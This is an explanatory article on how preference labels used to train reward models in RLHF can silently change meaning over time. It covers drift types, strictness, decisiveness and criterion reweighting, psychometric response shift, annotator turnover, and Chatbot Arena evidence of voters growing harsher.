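# Detecting when human preference data has silently changed its meaning

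## Preference labels, reward models and the assumption that labels keep their meaning

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge chose. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect large numbers of these labels and use them to train the models to give answers that people prefer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model on these labels to score any response, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

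Collecting the labels takes weeks or months, and a reward model normally learns from all of them together, so a choice made in March counts the same as one made in September. This is reasonable as long as the annotators (the people who choose, whether paid raters or ordinary users) apply the same standard in both months, meaning the same criteria, the same weight on each, and the same thresholds for a good enough response. If the standard changes, new labels have the same form as the old ones but no longer mean the same thing. Statisticians have many methods for detecting changes in a stream of data, many of them built for factories and sensors. Applying them to preference labels is possible but awkward, mainly because so much else in the stream changes too.

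### From a prompt to a label

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of many models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that choice but not the reason, which could be that the answer was correct, that it was more careful, or something else. An annotator who cares only about accuracy and one who cares mostly about caution would produce the same label.

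In commercial collection, Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer usually hires a vendor, agrees on a long document of instructions and corner cases, and receives the labels in weekly batches. A typical contract might run for six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and developers can expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. Other labels come from users, for example when ChatGPT shows someone two answers side by side and asks which is better.

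Companies publish little about preference labelling, so the best public figures are a few years old. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, gives some. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model and chose one according to written criteria for helpfulness or safety. They also graded how strongly they preferred it, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, because Meta kept adding annotators and the annotators worked faster with practice.

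Much else changed during those weeks. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, the responses came from newer and better versions of the model, and the average example grew from 547 tokens (pieces of words) to 1,008. The share of near-ties also rose steeply. Meta's explanation, that two good responses are harder to tell apart than two mediocre ones, is plausible. But the growing workforce might also have become less willing to state a clear preference, and the published shares are not enough to separate the two effects.

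It has not become easier to keep track of who is judging. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models and had dismissed several for using AI to do the work. If any of that work was preference labelling, some labels had changed from a person's judgement to a program's.

### From labels to scores

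The standard rule for turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of choosing response A over response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, σ is the logistic function, and the difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Suppose A scores 1.9 and B scores 1.5. The margin is 0.4 and σ(0.4) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60, so annotators should choose A about 60% of the time. A margin of zero gives an even chance, and a margin of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the margin, so a score has no natural zero and is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

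Developers fit the reward model by minimising a log-loss. For each label the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the reward model already gave the chosen response the higher score and large when it did not. With a margin of 0.4 in favour of A, the loss is 0.51 if the annotator chose A and 0.91 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model until the average loss over all labels stops falling. For a single pair with many labels, a little calculus gives the end point: if a share p of the labels favours A, the average loss is lowest at a margin of log(p / (1 − p)). With p at 0.6 this comes to 0.405, the margin of the example again. The fitted margin, in other words, reproduces the proportion of choices in the data, whatever produced that proportion. Real reward models see only a sparse sample of the possible comparisons and have to generalise from similar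 pairs, but they minimise the same loss.

Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, because a model that changes too much can score higher by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better responses.

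### The fixed-preference assumption

Let x denote a prompt together with its two responses, and y the label. The fitting procedure assumes that all labels are noisy draws from one fixed preference function, so each x has a single probability P(y|x), regardless of who gives the label or when. Under this assumption, disagreement between annotators is noise, and pooling more labels brings the estimate closer to P(y|x). If the true chance of choosing response A is 60%, an estimate from 100 independent labels has a standard error of about five percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 has a standard error of about half a point.

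Few developers state this assumption outright. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says mainstream reward models are built on the assumption that labels follow such a model, and that people have often adopted it unconsciously. Meta's training of Llama 3 is an example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records that Meta trained the models in six rounds, and that the reward model in each round used all the preference data available at the time, after filtering out pairs of similar responses. For direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the labels themselves, Meta used only the latest batches. It did so to match the current model's responses, according to the paper, and not because annotators might have changed their minds.

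There is a good case for pooling old and new labels. In the *Llama 2* project, reward model accuracy kept rising as weekly data accumulated and had not plateaued by the end, so a developer who discards old labels gives up some of that gain. The assumption that labels keep their meaning is also roughly true for much of the work. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think the usual reading of labels is a fair approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are evaluating, hold views that persist over time, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Comparisons in which one response is clearly better probably meet these conditions.

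Their example of a harder case is the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. These are differences between people, but one annotator, or a whole workforce, could also move from the first reading to the second over half a year. Lambert's lecture slides, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, say that preferences "drift during and after labeling" and treat this as a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly later. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to address it.

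### What pooling does when the standard moves

Suppose annotators compare a long, thorough response A with a brief response B. In March, they choose A 80% of the time. By September they have lost patience with long answers and choose it 30% of the time. A reward model fitted to March alone would give A a margin of about +1.39, and one fitted to September alone would give it about −0.85. If the training data combines equal numbers of labels from the two months, A wins 55% of the comparisons, for a margin of +0.20. The reward model then scores the two responses as nearly equal, although annotators clearly preferred A in March and B in September, and perhaps no annotator was ever close to indifferent. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not help, since it only makes the 55% estimate more precise.

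*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. The annotator's identity is the main example, and the date of the comparison is another. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fit to such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they win, on average, against all the others.

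The averaging can then produce an order that nobody held. Suppose everyone ranks three responses A, B, C in March and B, C, A in September. 60% of the labels come from March, and annotators compare every pair equally often.

| Pair | March | September | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins | B wins | A wins 60% |
| A against C | A wins | C wins | A wins 60% |
| B against C | B wins | B wins | B wins 100% |

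The average winning rate is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so the pooled reward model ranks them B, A, C, which was not the order in either month. It puts B above A even though most of the labels that compare the two directly favour A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same link to Borda count, and adds that it is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. With sparse data, it is harder to tell what rule a real reward model applies.

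Each standard's weight in the average depends on how many comparisons were labelled under it, not on how long it lasted or whether the developer would endorse it. In Meta's collection for *Llama 2*, the last three of the 14 weekly batches held 45% of all the comparisons. If the annotators' standard had changed just before those three batches (there is no evidence that it did), the final pool would have been a nearly even mixture of labels from a standard used for eleven weeks and one used for three.

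A lot of variation over time does no such damage. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers how an annotator's state, such as strain from sustained exposure to distressing material, affects their labels. If these effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they behave like ordinary noise and average out as the data grows. Effects that push in one direction for a long period remain, even when each annotator's state varies independently of the others'. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, so it explains how such a shift would get into a reward model but not how often one occurs.

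### Labels as a stream, and the two ways to be wrong

To detect a change in preference labels, a developer needs to put them in time order. A detector is a rule that reads a number computed from each label, such as 1 if the annotator chose the longer response and 0 if not. It raises an alarm when the labels received so far give enough evidence that the distribution of those numbers has changed. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the problem to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, where the task was to detect whether a production process had gone out of order. The aim is still to detect a change as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms under control.

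A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed. The opposite error is to notice a real change late, or never, and the usual measure of lateness is the detection delay, the number of labels between the change and the alarm. The two errors trade off against each other. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, simulated a stream of random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation one, and moved the mean to 0.1 at the 500th number, a shift too small to see on a plot. Their detector accumulates evidence and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm came 60 numbers after the change. A threshold of 1 would have allowed a much faster detection, except that it had already produced a false alarm at number 112. (This was a single simulated run, and the delay would differ in another.)

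At the pace of Meta's last weekly batch, one false alarm per 10,000 labels would mean about 25 false alarms a week. A delay of 60 labels would last only minutes at that pace, but a developer who receives the labels once a week cannot react before the delivery. After a false alarm, a team may set aside sound labels or pay for new ones, and Lambert puts even a smaller contract at around $500,000. If an alarm comes late, the reward model has already learned from the mixed labels, and the language model may have trained against it. The developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for a warning one week earlier.

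Only silent changes need a detector, because a developer that issues new guidelines knows the date and can separate the labels collected before and after it. In a silent change, nobody has altered a guideline, no field in the data records the change, and the file format stays the same, so every routine check on the file still passes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the RLHF datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, often a timestamp, and less reliably an annotator identifier. The datasets usually omit the annotator's workload, breaks and what they read beforehand.

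The preference label for the question about the South African president would stay the same if the standard silently changed from rewarding accuracy to rewarding caution, because GPT-4's answer wins under both. The change would show only in pairs where the more cautious response is the less accurate one, so a detector can find it only if the data stream contains enough of those pairs.

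## What it means for a preference label to change its meaning

Suppose the share of labels that favour the more cautious response rises over a summer. Annotators may have come to value caution more, a newer model may write better cautious answers, or the vendor may have hired different annotators. All three would produce the same rise, but the developer would need to respond differently to each. The terms for telling them apart come from research on data streams and from psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires.

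### Changes in the responses and changes in the judging

As before, x is a prompt together with its two responses and y is the label. The probability that a particular pair comes up and receives a particular label is a product of two parts:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x)

P(x) is the chance that pair x comes up for judging, and P(y|x) is the chance that it then receives label y. Drift is any lasting change in the product P(x)P(y|x). Real drift is a change in P(y|x). Covariate drift, or virtual drift, is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) also expresses real drift through the date of each label. If there is no real drift, the date doesn't help predict y once x is known.

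The same joint probability can also be factored as P(x|y) P(y). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis et al., 2020) links the choice of factorization to which variable causes the other. This second form suits problems like medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. In preference data, causation runs the other way, because the responses exist before anyone judges them.

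The overall rate at which annotators choose the longer response is an unreliable sign of drift, because it depends on the mix of questions and can hide changes that offset each other. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time on coding questions and 40% of the time on casual ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 55%. If the developer then asks for four coding questions to every casual one, the rate rises to 64%, although annotators' preferences haven't changed. If the mix instead stays equal and annotators move to 60% on coding questions and 50% on casual ones, the overall rate remains 55% despite the change in their preferences.

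Often both parts change together. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls this mixed drift. Meta's *Llama 2* collection certainly had covariate drift, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures whether it also had real drift.

When only P(y|x) changes, the prompts and responses look the same before and after, so a tool that monitors the text but ignores the labels won't detect the change. Souza and colleagues don't count one-off random deviations as drift, so if one annotator is careless for an afternoon, the resulting errors are label noise, even if there are a hundred of them.

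### Four shapes of drift

In sudden drift, the labeling standard changes all at once. For example, a vendor might issue a guideline on a Monday telling annotators to mark down answers that flatter the user, and all labels from Tuesday on would follow it.

In gradual drift, the data contains a mix of labels made under the old and new standards for a while, and the share made under the new one grows. This would happen if the vendor retrained one team of annotators each week, or if annotators who had learned the new guideline kept reverting to the old one.

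In incremental drift, the standard behind the labels changes by passing through intermediate standards. For example, people who read long answers all day may come to like shorter ones slightly more each week. Souza and colleagues note that neighbouring stages of this drift may be indistinguishable, so the change may not be noticeable in any single week.

In recurring drift, an earlier standard comes back. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of spending habits that return every holiday season. In preference data, this could happen when annotators who worked in the spring return in the autumn, after other people have labelled the summer batches.

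Some researchers treat incremental drift as a variety of gradual drift, and in preference data the two can be impossible to tell apart. In the earlier example, the longer response's chance of winning fell from 80% to 30%. Halfway through a gradual change, half the labels follow the old standard and half follow the new one, so the longer response wins 55% of the time. Halfway through an incremental change, every annotator might choose it 55% of the time. If each pair receives a single label and the file doesn't identify annotators, the two situations produce identical data. If the file did identify them, each annotator had labeled many pairs, and the change had spread from team to team, gradual drift would show one group of annotators near 80% and another near 30%.

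### Three ways for a standard to change

The shapes describe when a standard changes. What the change does to the labels depends on which part of the standard moved. Suppose, as a simplification, that an annotator judges responses on two criteria, accuracy and warmth, and scores response A as

r(A) = w₁ · accuracy(A) + w₂ · warmth(A) − c

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the criteria and c is the annotator's strictness. The chance of choosing A over B is

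P(A over B) = σ(d · (r(A) − r(B)))

where d is a positive number for the annotator's decisiveness. With d equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section. A change of standard can alter c, d or the weights.

**Case (a): strictness.** If an annotator becomes uniformly stricter, c rises by the same amount for both responses and drops out of the margin:

(r(A) − c) − (r(B) − c) = r(A) − r(B)

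Exam researchers use paired comparisons to keep differences in judges' severity from affecting results. In England, boards that set different exams in the same subject need to check that a given grade requires equally good work from each. In an older method, judges decided whether a script (a candidate's written work) was above or below a grade boundary, so the result depended on where each judge placed the boundary. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains why the boards switched to asking which of two scripts was better. A severe judge sees every script as worse than other judges do, but by the same amount for both scripts in a pair, so the severity doesn't affect the comparison. Bramley and Oates (2010), in *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, give the example of a severe judge who would award two pieces of work a B and a lenient one who would award both an A, but who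 can still agree on which piece is better.

The responses in the earlier example scored 1.9 and 1.5. Suppose an annotator considers any response above 1 acceptable, and then becomes stricter by one point. The scores fall to 0.9 and 0.5, so both responses are now unacceptable, but the margin is still 0.4 and the annotator still chooses A 60% of the time. The choices therefore don't reveal the change, and a reward model trained on them would learn the same margins as before. The change would show in star ratings, and in "both are bad" votes where the interface offers them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models such a vote as the voter's verdict when even the better response falls below a threshold.

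A change in strictness cancels out only if the annotator takes the same amount off both responses. Someone who becomes stricter only about factual errors takes more off the response with more errors, which in effect gives accuracy more weight. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) similarly say that a judge's bias is unimportant as long as the judges can perceive differences in quality on shared criteria.

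An option to declare a tie also reintroduces a threshold. Bramley notes that judges differ in how broadly they use a middle category, and that a wide enough category virtually guarantees that a study finds no difference between exam boards. The studies in that chapter avoided the problem by forcing a choice, and some told judges to toss a coin if they could not decide. Preference interfaces often offer a middle category, like the "unsure" option in Meta's collection, and annotators can start using it more freely without changing their view of any response. A "both are bad" button also changes the mix of pairs that end in a choice, because stricter annotators press it for pairs of weak responses instead of choosing between them.

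**Case (b): decisiveness.** A tired or hurried annotator may prefer the same responses as before but choose them less reliably, which lowers d in the formula. If d falls from 1 to 0.5, a margin of 0.4 has the effect of a margin of 0.2, and the chance of choosing A drops from 60% to 55%. For a margin of 2, the chance drops from 88% to 73%. Clearer instructions or more careful reading could raise d. Doubling it from 1 to 2 would raise the chance at a margin of 0.4 from 60% to 69%. As long as d is positive, the higher-scoring response is still more likely to be chosen, so a change in decisiveness never reverses a preference.

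Bramley's version of the formula contains the same constant, d, and he notes that the analyst can set it to 1 because the unit of the scale is arbitrary. That works for a single exercise. With labels from two periods, the analyst can set d to 1 in only one of them, and any difference from 1 in the other is a real quantity. By definition, this difference is real drift, because P(y|x) has changed. But each label is still evidence for the same response as before, only weaker or stronger.

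**Case (c): weights.** A change in the relative weights of the criteria can reverse choices. Suppose response A has an accuracy of 2 and a warmth of 0, and response B has an accuracy of 1 and a warmth of 1.5. Strictness drops out, so it can be left at zero. An annotator with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for warmth gives these scores:

r(A) = 1 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.0

r(B) = 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.6

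The margin is 0.4, so the annotator chooses A 60% of the time. Now the weights move to 0.6 and 0.8:

r(A) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2

r(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8

The margin is −0.6 and A's chance falls to 35%. Neither response has changed by a word.

The reversal depends on the ratio of the weights. A leads by 1 on accuracy and B leads by 1.5 on warmth, so the annotator favours A as long as the ratio of the warmth weight to the accuracy weight is below two thirds. The change raised this ratio from 0.4 to 1.33. The threshold differs between pairs, and a small reweighting reverses only the pairs that were already close. If one response is better on both criteria, no positive weights can reverse the choice. Halving both weights leaves their ratio unchanged and has the same effect as halving d, which is case (b).

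The table compares the three cases across different kinds of pairs. Each percentage is the chance that the annotator chooses the first response.

| First response compared with the second | Before the change | (a) Stricter | (b) Half as decisive | (c) Weights 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate by 1, less warm by 1.5 | 60% | 60% | 55% | 35% |
| More accurate by 1, equally warm | 73% | 73% | 62% | 65% |
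| Equally accurate, warmer by 1.5 | 65% | 65% | 57% | 77% |

A developer who looked only at the middle row would have trouble telling a loss of decisiveness from a reweighting, since both lower the percentage by a similar amount. The difference shows across several kinds of pairs. A loss of decisiveness moves every percentage towards 50%, while the reweighting makes annotators less sure about accuracy and surer about warmth, and it reverses their choice where the two conflict.

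### Measurement invariance and response shift

Psychometricians have long had to ask whether an answer means the same thing from different people or at different times. They call this property measurement invariance. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) uses Mellenbergh's definition, which requires that the relation between people's answers and the underlying trait not depend on their group or on when they answer. For a preference label, the underlying quantity might be how much more helpful one response is than the other. If labels are invariant, the same difference in helpfulness gives the same chance that the annotator chooses the more helpful response, whoever the annotator is and whenever they choose.

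Strict forms of invariance rarely hold. Van De Schoot and colleagues describe a study that measured post-traumatic stress in soldiers before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq. The soldiers' thresholds for choosing each answer had changed so much that the two sets of scores were virtually impossible to compare, and the researchers recommended treating them as measures of separate things. Preference data may not shift that much, but a developer should not assume invariance over six months.

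Health researchers study a special case of the problem, which they call response shift. The term dates from 1979, when Howard and colleagues studied a training programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard argued that the training had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea from this study to a widely used definition by Sprangers and Schwartz, which includes three causes.

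Recalibration is a change in a person's internal scale. A patient rates chronic back pain as 5 out of 10, then suffers the much worse pain of a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain as 3. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes uniform recalibration, in which all ratings move by the same amount, from non-uniform recalibration, a "stretch or shrink" of the scale. Uniform recalibration corresponds to case (a). Non-uniform recalibration is close to case (b), but only if the random variation in the annotator's judgement does not stretch along with the scale. If the variation does stretch with it, the annotator's choices stay the same.

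Reprioritisation, case (c), is a change in what matters most. After a car crash that leaves lasting physical damage, relationships may come to count for more in someone's quality of life than physical ability does. Reconceptualisation is a change in the concept, as when a person who has been through depression starts to count exhaustion as part of mental health. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* (Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues, 2021) treats reconceptualisation as an extreme form of reweighting, in which a component has a weight of zero at one time but not at the other. An annotator makes this kind of change when they start to consider whether a response admits uncertainty, which they had never done before.

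The correspondence is useful but not exact, because patients usually give ratings and annotators make choices. Recalibration can badly distort a patient's ratings, but if it shifts an annotator's judgments of two responses equally, it doesn't change which one they choose. For developers who train on choices, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation are the more serious risks.

The type of shift a researcher finds can also depend on the statistical model. Testa and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 258 patients with colorectal cancer at diagnosis and again six months later. When they modelled pain and fatigue as effects of quality of life, the role of pain appeared to have changed, which suggested reprioritisation. When they modelled pain and fatigue as components of quality of life, they found no shift. The estimated improvement in quality of life was nearly the same in both models, at 3.87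 and 3.53 points out of 100. An analyst of preference labels faces a similar choice about which criteria to include. If accurate answers in a dataset tend to be longer and annotators start to penalise length, an analyst who has left length out may conclude that annotators care less about accuracy.

Vanier and colleagues define response shift as an effect that occurs whenever change in the thing being measured does not fully explain the change in scores. Sébille and colleagues add that such a mismatch is necessary but not sufficient evidence of response shift, because researchers must also rule out other explanations. Likewise, a change in preference labels is not sufficient evidence that their meaning has changed.

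### Disagreement, new annotators and a changing world

Annotators can disagree for years without any drift. If 60% of them always choose A and 40% always choose B, the probability of choosing A, P(y|x), stays at 60%, even though no individual is uncertain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories in *Diverging Preferences*, and found that most disagreements came from causes such as underspecified tasks or differences over response style rather than simple noise. Disagreement like this becomes a problem for drift detection when the share of annotators on each side changes.

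That can happen through turnover alone. Suppose one group of annotators chooses A 80% of the time and another chooses it 30% of the time, and no member of either group ever changes. If the pool starts with nine annotators from the first group for every one from the second, and all of them work equally fast, A wins 75% of the comparisons. Once the second group makes up 60% of the pool, A wins only 50%. In general,

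P(y|x) = Σ share(g) · P(y|x, g)

where the sum runs over the groups g, and share(g) is the proportion of labels that come from each group. The left side changes if the shares change, if the groups' own probabilities change, or both.

Whether turnover counts as real drift therefore depends on what x contains. If x is only the prompt and the responses, P(y|x) has changed and there is real drift. If x also includes the annotator's identity, P(y|x) is constant and the change is covariate drift, because the mix of people has changed and the mix of texts has not. Both descriptions are consistent with the glossary of data streams. Turnover and a change in the annotators' own judgment have the same effect on training a reward model that never receives the annotator's identity, but they leave the developer with very different options. After turnover, the old labels are still accurate records of what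 one group prefers, and the developer could restore the original balance by giving more weight to that group's labels. If the annotators themselves now judge differently, no reweighting of the new labels will restore the old standard. The clearest terms are "change of annotator pool" for turnover and "change of standard" for a change in how the same people judge.

A change in the world can also alter P(y|x) while the standard stays the same. Khan and Sadaoui's example of real drift is a model that predicts illness from symptoms, where an update in medical knowledge or a new strain changes the probability of the illness given the same symptoms. In preference data, an example is the question about the South African president. In 2017, an annotator who cared only about accuracy should have preferred the answer "Jacob Zuma" to one that named Cyril Ramaphosa. After Ramaphosa took over in February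 2018, that annotator should have preferred the other answer by the same standard.

In the terms of case (c), the accuracy scores of the two answers changed but the weights did not. So this is real drift, but it does not violate measurement invariance, because the label still measures accuracy in the same way. A developer has good reason to retire the old label, but no reason to doubt that annotator's other judgements from 2017.

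Real drift can even be an improvement. Suppose a developer writes a guideline asking annotators to prefer harmless responses, and many of them assume that refusing is always safer. They choose refusals even to questions like how much paracetamol an adult can safely take. The developer then revises the guideline to explain that refusing an ordinary medical question can itself do harm, and the choices on such pairs reverse within days. P(y|x) has changed suddenly, and so has the relation between the label and harmlessness, so invariance fails. But the developer wanted the same thing all along, and the earlier labels misrepresented it. A detector that uses only the choices would raise the same alarm if the annotators had moved from a correct reading to a mistaken one. The size of the change doesn't show which standard is right, so someone has to decide.

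The word "helpful" combines several of these difficulties. Some people read it as "informative" and others as "supportive", which Ghafouri and colleagues class as a failure of measurement invariance between people. They point out that checking whether annotators repeat their own answers will not reveal this split, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be perfectly consistent. If people understand the word in the same way but want different things, a developer might train separate reward models for them, but if they understand it differently, the instructions need fixing.

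Even badly conflicting readings cause no drift as long as each annotator keeps to one reading and the mix of annotators is stable. Suppose the informative readers have the weights 1 and 0.4 from case (c) and the supportive readers have the weights 0.6 and 0.8. If three quarters of the labels come from informative readers, the more accurate response A wins about 54% of the time against the warmer response B. If the vendor's next intake reverses those proportions, A's share falls to about 42%. The majority preference has switched from A to B, just as it would under a reweighting, although no annotator has changed how they read the word.

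## Evidence that people's standards of judgment change over time

The largest set of evidence on whether people come to judge AI responses differently is from Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and then vote for one, declare a tie or choose "both are bad". Chen and colleagues used votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to study whether voters had become harder to please. Most other evidence comes from less closely related research, including work on image labelling, psychology experiments and exam marking.

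### Votes on models that did not change

On a site like this, the models and the voters normally change together. To hold the models constant, Chen and colleagues kept only votes between models that do not change. These models were either dated versions that some vendors publish and do not alter, such as gpt-4-0314, or open models with a single published set of weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. The study compared the votes on each pair with earlier votes on the same pair. Any change in the verdicts on a pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site ran.

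The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month within the same pair. In a simpler check without regression, the share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The direction of the change is more certain than its speed. The estimate was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis. The estimated rise is about 1.5 points a month for the fourteen pairs, but 1.1 for the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months. The 1.5-point figure mostly describes 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast.

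The raw figures for the whole site barely show that voters became harsher. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved so much that a typical model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the first. The better responses lowered the share of "both are bad" votes by almost as much as harsher voting raised it.

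Chen and colleagues tested several explanations that do not involve the voters:

- **Harder prompts.** The log records each prompt's language, length and difficulty tags. Controlling for these gave 1.57 points a month, and easy English prompts alone gave 1.30.
- **Different settings.** A vendor can run an unchanged model with new instructions or length limits. Pairs of models whose answers kept a stable length still showed a rise of 1.16 points a month.
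- **A new interface.** Programmers changed the voting page 56 times. Using only the trends between one change and the next gave 1.03 points a month.

The log does not contain the prompts, so they may have become harder in ways the tags miss. Of the eighteen models with enough votes, seventeen showed a significant rise on their own pairs. The average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month, but it fell to 0.19 when the researchers subtracted the monthly change estimated from pairs that did not include the model in question. It seems unlikely that so many vendors degraded their models at the same time.

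### The same voters and new ones

Votes may become harsher because different people are voting, because the same people have become stricter, or both. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. Within the same identifier, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. The most direct check used 11,642 votes in which the same identifier judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, and found a rise of 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68. Each identifier comes from a network address, so two people in one household may share one, but turnover alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent rise.

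Voters who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote. On the same pair, the chance that this vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later that a voter arrived. These people had no recorded history on the site, so they probably brought higher expectations from other chatbots, although the log doesn't include what else they had used.

Voters' standards don't seem to jump after a single good answer. The strength of the models in a voter's previous comparison had no measurable effect on the next verdict, or, when the researchers compared each voter with themselves, stronger models were followed by a very slightly milder verdict. This fits a standard that rises over weeks of use.

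### Why the choices held steadier

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties did not change. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two thirds, and this share showed no detectable trend in 2024. The 95% interval for its total change over more than seven months reached only 1.9 points in either direction. In the same period, "both are bad" gained roughly 14 points as a share of all votes.

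A uniform rise in strictness would produce this pattern, since it cancels out when people choose between two responses. Chen and colleagues also give a psychological reason. Someone choosing between two answers on the screen can compare them directly, whereas someone deciding whether either is acceptable must use a standard from memory, which can change. "Both are bad" votes also remove some comparisons from the set of choices, so the stronger model's share stays flat only if raters would have preferred it about as often in those comparisons as in the ones that remain.

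The 2023 record is less clear. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 onward it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The fall is weak evidence because people cast few votes in those early months, on a small set of models. If it was real, it is large enough to matter. For a single pair, a drop of a quarter in the decisiveness d would lower the stronger model's share from 72% to 67%.

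Two limits affect how far these results apply to training data. First, the data end in August 2024. Models have become much better since then, and standards may have kept rising with them or levelled off. Second, the voters were volunteers who enjoy comparing chatbots and had no written criteria. The standards of paid annotators with a long guideline may change less, or may change when the responses no longer resemble the guideline's examples.

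The votes also can't show whether people raised their threshold or looked more closely. A voter who has learned to check citations will find more faults in the same answer. This difference matters for preference labels because closer reading may affect one response more than the other.

### Changes within a working session

Judgment can also change within an hour. For the image dataset CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship or truck. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) used the recorded order of the answers to compare each worker's accuracy on the first hundred images with accuracy on the second hundred. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for eighteen workers, nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks, extra questions meant to catch careless work.

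Workers' accuracy declined in different ways. One worker passed nine of ten checks but fell to about 15% accuracy for roughly twenty images, then recovered completely. Another passed eight, was nearly perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering. Other workers labelled the same images accurately, so the images did not cause the declines.

Only 18 of the 2,571 workers (0.7%) lost more than ten points of accuracy. If every worker had the average accuracy of 94.9% throughout, one or two would still lose that much by chance. The dataset therefore shows that large declines within a session happen but are rare on a short, easy task.

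Judgments may shift more over time when the work is harder. Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that the radiologists correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, a difference of about 110 more false positives per 1,000 cancer-free cases.

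Both findings concern accuracy, which can change even when people's standards don't. A bored worker might start pressing buttons at random while keeping the same idea of what a cat looks like. In preference data, the same lapse would pull choices towards 50%, like the loss of decisiveness in case (b). The mammography result is more ambiguous, because specificity alone does not distinguish between two explanations. Tired readers might make more errors of every kind, or they might lower their threshold for calling something suspicious, in which case they would also catch more cancers.

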